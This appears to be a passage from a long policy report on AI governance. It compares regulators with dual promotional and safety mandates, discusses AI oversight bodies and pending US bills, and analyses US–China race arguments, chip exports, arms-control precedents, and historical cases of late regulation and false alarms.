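The agency's interest in revenue doesn't fully explain its failures. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the MMS's mistakes had also left billions of dollars in royalties uncollected (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). If the agency had been sacrificing safety for revenue, it should have collected that money. Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulatory agencies, points out in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that its revenue collectors and drilling regulators already worked in separate divisions. He thinks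 the MMS was mostly responding to demands from Congress and successive presidents for more domestic oil. If so, its leaders would have faced the same pressure even if the agency had collected no revenue.

### Whether separation is enough

The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence against separating promotion from regulation than it first appears, because Congress had changed the FAA's legal duties but not its organization or its dependence on manufacturers. Boeing also withheld information, which could have misled even an agency concerned only with safety.

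The NRC is a better test because Congress gave it no role in developing reactors. Four years after the NRC opened, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, and a presidential commission found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many of its staff had come from the AEC and kept their old habits. In late 2001 the NRC considered ordering the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection but let it run for several more weeks. Inspectors then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. Other critics say the NRC instead holds back nuclear power with excessive rules.

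A dual mandate doesn't always produce disasters. American aviation became much safer while the FAA still had a duty to promote the industry, partly because airlines lose customers after crashes. Famous inquiries are also a biased sample, since nobody appoints a commission to study an agency that handles conflicting duties well. Carrigan tried to avoid this bias by comparing the scores that the White House budget office gave federal programs in the 2000s. Regulators that also had other jobs scored lower on average, though the scores only roughly measure how well an agency protects people.

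Separation seems to help, but it leaves three of the original problems. The new regulator may still depend on the industry for facts, as the FAA depended on Boeing. It may lack expert staff, as Brian warned when she supported dividing the MMS. And it still answers to politicians, who can restore the promotional duty. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

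### Where governments have put AI oversight

None of the main AI oversight bodies is independent of a department that wants the industry to grow.

| Body | Location | Promotional role | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Supports the adoption of American AI and opposes burdensome foreign rules | Tests models by agreement |
| AI Security Institute | British technology ministry | None of its own, but the ministry seeks AI investment | Tests models by agreement |
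| AI Office | European Commission's technology directorate | Supports AI research and adoption | Helps the Commission demand information, impose fines and restrict models |
| Under Secretary for AI Security (proposed) | US Commerce Department | None stated, but the department promotes exports | Would write rules and license outside assessors |

The American body has the clearest dual mandate. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, Lutnick promised that the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the fall of 2026. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from its parent institute, NIST, describes it as "industry's primary point of contact"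 in the government. Its staff must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, so the officials who look for dangers in American models also argue against foreign rules on them. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) put supporting AI adoption in the American economy first among the center's five areas of work and secure AI deployment fourth.

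The center's silence since the summer resembles the AEC's handling of its cooling tests, but the cause is unclear. Congress asked in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. NIST still features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on the center's page, and bad news about a foreign competitor doesn't embarrass a promoter of American AI. But the center was also in disarray. The Associated Press reports that the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that his replacement resigned a few months later. A small staff without a permanent head might publish little even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

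Moving the center away from the Commerce Department may not make it more independent. In October, the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. But Carrigan's account of the MMS suggests that pressure for growth often comes from elected leaders, and the move would bring the evaluators closer to a president who wants American dominance in AI. A House committee has approved a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) lets the commerce secretary study moving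 the center, but both options it names are inside the department.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a position more like NISA's. It has no duty to promote AI, but its ministry also wants companies to build data centers in Britain. The institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, and a company that disliked its findings could withhold the next one, which gives the institute another reason to be tactful. This problem would remain even if the institute left the ministry.

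The EU's AI Office most resembles the AEC, because it promotes AI and also helps enforce binding rules on the most powerful models. Its enforcement powers are still new, and a serious safety problem at Mistral, which many European politicians want to succeed, would be a good test of them.

### A new regulator in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much more of the kind of power the AEC had. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the commerce secretary would appoint the new under secretary, so the official in charge of AI safety would owe the job to someone also responsible for American exports. Under the bill, a company's precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, but officials in a department that promotes AI are likely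 to estimate them generously. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold at which a model comes under the law but could not lower it. The regulator therefore could not extend the law to smaller models that turned out to be dangerous.

The bill also partly resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing. Each of the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures. These assessors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, because they would work for separate firms and the government could revoke their licenses. But the developer would still choose and pay them, so a strict assessor could lose a client. The bill's drafters seem aware of this risk, since they ask Congress's audit office to report every year on the assessors'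 independence.

An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This would protect companies from conflicting orders, but nobody else could act if the secretary hesitated for the sake of the industry.

Other bills divide the work among agencies. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA has no duty to help AI companies grow, but it uses AI models to find weaknesses in software, so it could value the capabilities that make a model dangerous. The AEC had a similar conflict because it built bombs as well as regulating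 reactors. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Department before using them.

The AEC licensed reactors, and the public could take a license as assurance that a plant was safe. CAISSI and Britain's institute, by contrast, mostly test AI models and can't license them, so a dual mandate can't lead either body to issue a lenient license. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISSI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which would make CAISSI's promotional duties matter much more. Those duties wouldn't necessarily make it lenient with every company, as the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June shows.

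A testing body without legal powers can influence a developer mainly through what it tells other people. The AEC's expert panel couldn't block the reactor near Detroit, but its warning led to reform because a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about it. Secrecy may therefore do more damage at a body that only tests than at one that can refuse a license. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish redacted audits and the secretary to send Congress every emergency order. The summary from Trahan's office doesn't mention any duty to explain a decision to ignore an assessor's warning.

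## Rivalry between states as a reason not to regulate

A regulator with no duty to promote AI could still go easy on the industry for fear of helping China. An article in Mint, an Indian newspaper, gives the usual version of this worry: a pause in training frontier models could hardly last, because the United States and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". As an argument against safety rules, it has four steps:

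1. The state that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.
2. Safety rules slow the leader's developers.
3. The rival will not slow down too.
4. Safety rules are therefore unsafe for the leading state, however dangerous AI is.

### Objections and replies

Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, quotes Trump's version of the decisive advantage, "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. The atomic bomb gives a reason to doubt this. For four years only the United States had the bomb, and it still couldn't keep the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Believers in a decisive advantage reply that AI can help build its successor, so a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. But developers warn about this same self-improvement,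 so anyone who gives this reply has also accepted one of the main reasons for safety rules.

Many proposed rules would hardly slow anyone down. Publishing a safety policy takes up lawyers' time rather than computing time, and requiring companies to guard their models against theft would protect the American lead. Other rules would slow companies more. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days delayed each new model by its full length, the delays would add up to six to nine months over three generations of models. That matters a great deal if China is a year behind, but much less if it is five years behind. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", which makes it harder for him to argue that there is no time for a 30-day test.

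People have also used the race argument against rules that have little to do with the race. The AI Now Institute reports that the argument was one of the main ones made against a federal data protection law and against a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. Better privacy for Americans seems unlikely to have given China a decisive advantage. AI Now concludes that talk of an arms race protects companies by making any demand for accountability look like a threat to the nation. That is a good reason to ask how much a particular rule would slow development, but the race argument could still be correct even if it helps companies.

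The claim that China will not slow down is hard to test from outside. China already regulates chatbots, though mainly their content, and its leaders have no obvious wish to lose control of AI. Defenders of the race argument can reply that outsiders cannot see what Chinese laboratories are doing. But the United States can slow China without its cooperation by restricting sales of advanced chips, and use some of the time it gains to work on safety.

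Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if falling behind is worse than the danger that racing creates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American laboratories at the frontier "the best defense" against Chinese models, which he blames for cyberattacks. This is plausible for hacking, where a stronger model can find and fix weaknesses before a weaker one exploits them. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because an American model that escaped would endanger Americans too. The usual reply is that somebody will build such a model anyway, so the more careful country should do it first, but this reasoning no longer favors a country that drops its precautions in order to win.

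### Two states and two tables

A simple game shows when racing makes sense. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The numbers are illustrative, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would do better by racing.

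Now suppose that a state racing alone has a one-in-four chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −4. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to

$$0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$$

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains, but should still race if B races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability $q$, restraint is worth $3q$ to A and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$, or $1+q$, so A should restrain if $q$ is above one half.

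The second table understates the danger, because a disaster would probably hurt both states and could also happen when both race. Suppose a disaster leaves each state with −4, whoever causes it. A state that restrains while its rival races then has an expected payoff of −1. If the chance of disaster when both race were above 40 percent, joining the race would be worth less than −1, so restraint would be the better choice even against a racing rival.

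People who want to race and people who want to restrain AI may therefore have the same values and disagree only about how dangerous AI is and whether states can check on each other. Checking helps in both tables. If B can quickly detect that A is racing, B can start racing too, and A's advantage doesn't last long enough to be worth 4.

But *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modeled a race between AI developers. The danger grew when the teams knew more about each other's capabilities, because a team in a close race has more reason to cut corners. States would need evidence that their rival was holding back, rather than evidence of how strong it was.

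### What chip exports reveal

What American officials say about the race can be compared with their decisions on selling AI chips to China. If rivalry drove those decisions, one would expect strict limits on the sale of chips that can train powerful models, whereas commercial interest would lead officials to allow sales.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran together at 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform $10^{26}$ operations,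 the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in less than three weeks.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent blames a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, which are trying to develop their own chips. The approvals are therefore better evidence of American priorities than of how much computing power China gained.

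Commercial interest explains the sales better than rivalry does, but they don't rule out rivalry as a motive. Supporters of the sales, including Huang, argue that American chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Chinese chip makers. On that view, selling is a way to win the race, though the shortage of orders suggests that it isn't working very well. The sales were also part of a wider bargain. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes eased American controls on chips such as the H200 alongside a Chinese suspension of controls on rare earths and critical minerals, which American manufacturers need.

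The conflict between the two motives became public on October 29, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply China with restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair, but the claim that the former executive worked for Chinese intelligence remains an allegation, and Trump said he didn't know whether she was a spy, according to Gândul's *Reacția lui Donald Trump*, a Romanian report. Even if she was a spy, that wouldn't show that Huang had passed on secrets or that the relationship had affected export policy.

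Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia lost roughly \$1 trillion in market value within days. On November 17 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vance then pressed the directors, who reinstated him on November 23. *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Trump, the board had asked him for assurance on national security. Trump said publicly that the government had no reason to think Huang's return was a risk and no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

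If rivalry had been Trump's main concern, he might have been expected to wait for Nvidia's investigation to finish. Mediafax's *Trump a câștigat până la 15 milioane de dolari din acțiunile Nvidia* reports that he instead argued that losing Huang's abilities would be the greater threat. So he too appealed to national security, but the theory of structural power also predicts that a president would respond to a trillion-dollar fall in the market. Mediafax, citing the Financial Times, adds that Trump may have owned up to 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September. He may therefore have had a personal interest, but this doesn't prove that it influenced him.

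Yet his administration was tightening the controls in the same weeks. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, and a week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist. The rule could matter more than the H200 approvals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centers would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

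Congress has been more consistent. Members of both parties want to put chip restrictions into the annual defense bill, with support from Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Fear of China explains this well, but the restrictions would apply to what Nvidia sells abroad, not to how American developers build AI, so legislators can act on rivalry without addressing the hazards that Amodei and Altman describe.

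The White House gave more weight to the race when it argued against AI regulation than when it approved chip sales. Many officials are probably sincerely concerned about rivalry, and that concern can also lead a government to treat developers more strictly, as when it restricted models on security grounds in June. But a government that thought a few months' lead would decide the century would have been unlikely to approve 880,000 chips for its rival, so rivalry alone doesn't explain its reluctance to regulate.

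### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they established a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue also had a more ambitious aim, to share best practices for testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

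The two leaders met again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. It adds that President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to humans. The new understanding would be broader, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

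Contacts have continued since then. On December 1 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

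None of these agreements would slow the development of AI or give either government new power over its own companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. Xi has asked for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. These are calls for safeguards rather than for slower development. They are also fairly weak evidence of China's intentions, because a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the country ahead.

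Trump said after Shenzhen that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". If fear of China were his only objection to regulation, China's willingness to regulate too should have removed much of it, but he still set a financial condition.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Rivals with much worse relations have agreed to limit a dangerous technology. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the Americans and Soviets close to nuclear war less than a year earlier.

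They had been negotiating since 1958 and had wanted to ban underground tests as well, but instruments of the time couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for at least seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered three. The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and reached agreement in Moscow in less than two weeks.

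Tests above ground were much easier to detect because they released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far away. The Americans had discovered the first Soviet test this way in 1949. A government that cheated would soon have been caught, and its rivals could have resumed their own tests, so cheating offered little gain. Neither side had to trust the other or admit inspectors, as the Baruch Plan would have required.

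The treaty was also easy to accept because it let both countries keep developing weapons through underground tests. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous program of underground tests and readiness to resume the banned ones. Public fear of fallout, which had turned up in milk and in children's teeth, gave the leaders a further reason to agree. The treaty reduced the fallout, though France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere afterward.

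Some of the conditions that made the treaty possible also exist for AI. Two countries dominate the technology, their leaders meet often, and the incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. But AI training produces nothing as detectable abroad as fallout. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its chips are being used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. Counting the data centers inside China would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

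Better instruments might solve part of this problem. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training run. The system would need more research, a reliable record of who owns the chips, and governments willing to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union was mostly unwilling to admit them. Export controls may provide some of the groundwork, because Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

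A limit on the size of training runs would be the easiest to verify in this way, since large runs need many chips for weeks or months. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a new model to help develop its successor would be much harder to verify, because compliance depends on what a company's researchers do with a model they already have. A violation could look innocent from outside, as an underground nuclear test could in 1963.

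## Late action, false alarms and the case for restraint

The last of the five explanations for weak responses to AI is that governments often wait to regulate a technology until people can see the damage. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, came only after fallout had reached children's teeth. But waiting isn't always a mistake, because some warnings are wrong.

A regulator can err by acting too late on a real hazard or by regulating a claimed hazard that later proves unfounded (a false alarm). Acting on every warning would prevent the first error but often lead to the second, and always waiting for proof would do the reverse.

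A simple rule balances the two errors. If a hazard is real with probability $p$, would do damage $H$, and would cost $C$ to prevent, the government should act when

$$p \times H > C$$

The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a hazard is real, in which case it would do \$100 billion of damage, and preventing it would cost \$10 billion. The expected damage is \$20 billion, so the rule favors action. Now suppose researchers will know the truth in a year and only \$10 billion of the damage would happen by then. A government that waits loses nothing if the alarm is false and \$20 billion if the hazard is real, half in damage and half in the cost of preventing the rest. Its expected loss is therefore \$4 billion, less than the \$10 billion it would spend by acting at once.

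Waiting becomes a bad choice if half the damage comes in the first year, because the expected loss is then \$12 billion. The two kinds of danger that AI developers describe differ in how quickly the damage might come. Hacking tends to come in many separate incidents that governments can learn from, while an AI system that escaped human control might do most of its damage before anyone understood what had happened.

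### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting can also make prevention more expensive. If the cost in the example rose from \$10 billion to \$50 billion during the year, the expected loss from waiting would again be \$12 billion. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and control has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

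The European Union has already met the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. The first draft of its AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Collingridge thought governments should prefer technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, rather than simply regulate sooner, because their forecasts will often be wrong.

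Political scientists have studied why regulation often comes late. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that major laws tend to pass when officials notice a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood is favorable, all at the same time. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm, can briefly bring these conditions together. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster has more effect when organized groups are ready to use it. Congress had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s but passed the Oil Pollution Act only in 1990, seventeen months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

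### Leaded gasoline

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead made engines run more smoothly. Soon after production began, workers in all three plants that made it became psychotic, and a number died, according to *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (Needleman, 1997). The manufacturers temporarily stopped production. In May 1925 the government held a one-day meeting to decide whether the fuel raised "a public health question" (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a conference*, 1925).

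Many experts warned of the dangers that day, as Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma in his book 55 years later.

A committee of seven scientists then spent several months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban but cautioned that wider use over many years could have different effects, and asked for public money to continue the research. Congress didn't provide the money, and industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. The deaths in the factories had quickly led to changes there. The harm to children's brains was much larger in total but never produced a focusing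 event, because no doctor could attribute a particular child's injury to gasoline.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finally ordered cuts to the lead in gasoline in 1973. One reason was that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the EPA also set limits on health grounds, in case somebody invented a converter that didn't use platinum. Manufacturers sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled against them, saying that the EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of injury.

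The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996. The average blood lead level of young American children had already fallen by about four-fifths between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the conference.

### Medicines after two disasters

American drug law changed much faster once there were identifiable victims. President Franklin Roosevelt's administration had proposed a stronger law in 1933, but the bill was still stuck in Congress in 1937, when a Tennessee company sold a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and hadn't tested the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, and officials could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on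 the label falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

Within a year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, which is similar to the time limit De Mooy proposes for reviews of AI models.

The next major reform followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had already introduced a bill on drug prices and standards, but his colleagues had weakened it. After the Washington Post reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it that October.

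The new law ended approval by default and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law. Congress had responded to a safety disaster partly with a rule on effectiveness, which fit Kefauver's original purpose better than the disaster. A focusing event can therefore help a bill that is already available, even when the bill doesn't fit the hazard very well.

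The 1962 law may also have gone too far. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. The dispute is hard to settle partly because patients who die while a good medicine awaits approval rarely know that it could have helped them. Officials get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, so a regulator with the power to block products can become too cautious, whereas the danger in a dual mandate is that the regulator becomes too lenient.

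### What histories of ignored warnings leave out

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a large collection of cases like leaded gasoline, covers tobacco smoke, mercury poisoning and the pesticide DDT, among others. It repeats twelve lessons from the first volume, including the advice to avoid "paralysis by analysis". A passage from the first volume's preface, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, suggests that officials' lack of political will delayed action more than any shortage of trusted information did.

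This matches what happened to the atomic scientists' warnings. But the collection includes most of its cases because a warning went unheeded and later proved right, so they can show how governments miss real hazards but not how often warnings are correct.

The agency noticed this gap and included a study of false alarms in its second volume. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later science showed, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Only four met both conditions: a campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra planting of corn against a blight that never returned.

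About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. In some of the other cases no government had acted, as with the false claim that a measles vaccine causes autism.

The figure of four in 88 is good evidence against the critics whose books supplied most of the cases, but it isn't the share of all warnings that prove false. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the false alarms would slightly outnumber the real risks. The definition of a false alarm also excludes any rule against a real hazard, even one that costs far more than it saves. It would fit AI especially badly, because nobody could show with high confidence that an AI system would never have escaped human control. Rules against that danger could therefore hardly ever count as a false alarm, however unnecessary they were.

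### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. Health officials knew of no case in which a new strain had appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The vaccine appears to have caused a rare paralysis in roughly one of every 100,000 recipients, and the government halted the campaign in December.

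The decision to prepare was easier to defend than the result suggests. The government set aside \$135 million for the vaccine, while the 1968 pandemic had cost \$3.9 billion and about 33,000 American lives, according to Hansen and Tickner. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, the spending was justified as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent, even without putting a separate value on the lives.

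The avoidable mistake was going ahead with vaccination without waiting for a clearer sign of an epidemic. One member of the advisory committee had suggested storing the vaccine until such a sign appeared. The committee's minutes record no real discussion of this, though some experts said that the director of the Center for Disease Control considered it privately and feared that distribution would take too long. Stockpiling would have let the government prepare at low cost before committing to the riskier step of vaccinating people. A government could prepare for AI in the same way by training inspectors and passing an emergency powers law before deciding to stop any particular model.

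### Did safety rules make nuclear power too expensive?

People who fear excessive regulation often cite nuclear power. They argue that safety rules made reactors so expensive that American utilities burned coal instead, and that air pollution from coal killed far more people than reactors would have. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels, so if unnecessary rules stopped its growth, they did great harm.

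In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of new American reactors more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed most of the increase to stricter regulatory standards. Rules that changed during construction were especially expensive because builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

However, Hansen and Tickner point out that the decline began well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so utilities cut back on coal plants as well. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in a 2020 study that most of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses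 such as engineering and supervision. But some of the extra engineering was a response to safety rules, so the finding doesn't show how much the rules cost.

The early decline shows that fear after Three Mile Island didn't by itself stop nuclear construction. The rules of the early 1970s may also have contributed, since they probably raised costs a good deal. Some of that expense came from regulating late, because the Atomic Energy Commission had licensed large reactors before it resolved basic doubts about emergency cooling. Utilities then had to pay for the resulting changes during construction. If AI companies expect strict rules eventually, they may prefer to know them before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

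### The case for restraint in AI

A government could take the developers' warnings seriously and still conclude that most of the proposed rules are a mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made one of the most developed arguments for this view. In a 2024 essay on existential risk, they argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate that of an asteroid impact from physics, but neither method works for a disaster that has never happened and that no tested theory describes. If the probability $p$ is a guess, so is the expected harm $p \times H$. And if officials take the harm $H$ to be the end of humanity, almost any guess at $p$ will justify almost any rule.

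In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether a catastrophe would arrive suddenly. Companies and public institutions take years to change how they work, so a powerful model doesn't immediately gain power over the world. They would rather strengthen defenses where harm could occur, such as in computer security, than restrict the models. Such defenses work against any attacker, including one whose model came from a country that doesn't restrict them. They wrote before AI agents broke into real companies in 2026, though those intrusions arguably strengthen the case for better computer security.

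Existing law covers many harms. Adam Thierer has argued this at the R Street Institute, pointing to laws on fraud, product liability, consumer protection and discrimination, which apply whether or not a company used AI. Breaking into computers is also illegal. A new statute might add paperwork while banning little that is now legal.

New rules could also target the wrong models. A threshold based on the computing power used in training will miss dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less. Strict rules delay useful products along with harmful ones, and the people who would have benefited, like patients waiting for a drug, may never know what they lost. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, favors a light-touch law that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation.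 He adds that a stricter law would probably not survive Trump's veto.

Rules could also concentrate power, either in the few companies able to obtain a license or in a government that can stop any model. Such a government could also decide which political opinions a chatbot may express. Thierer warned in 2023 that a global body strong enough to control AI development could itself be a serious danger. Someone who fears tyranny more than runaway AI could reasonably oppose level 4 powers for this reason alone.

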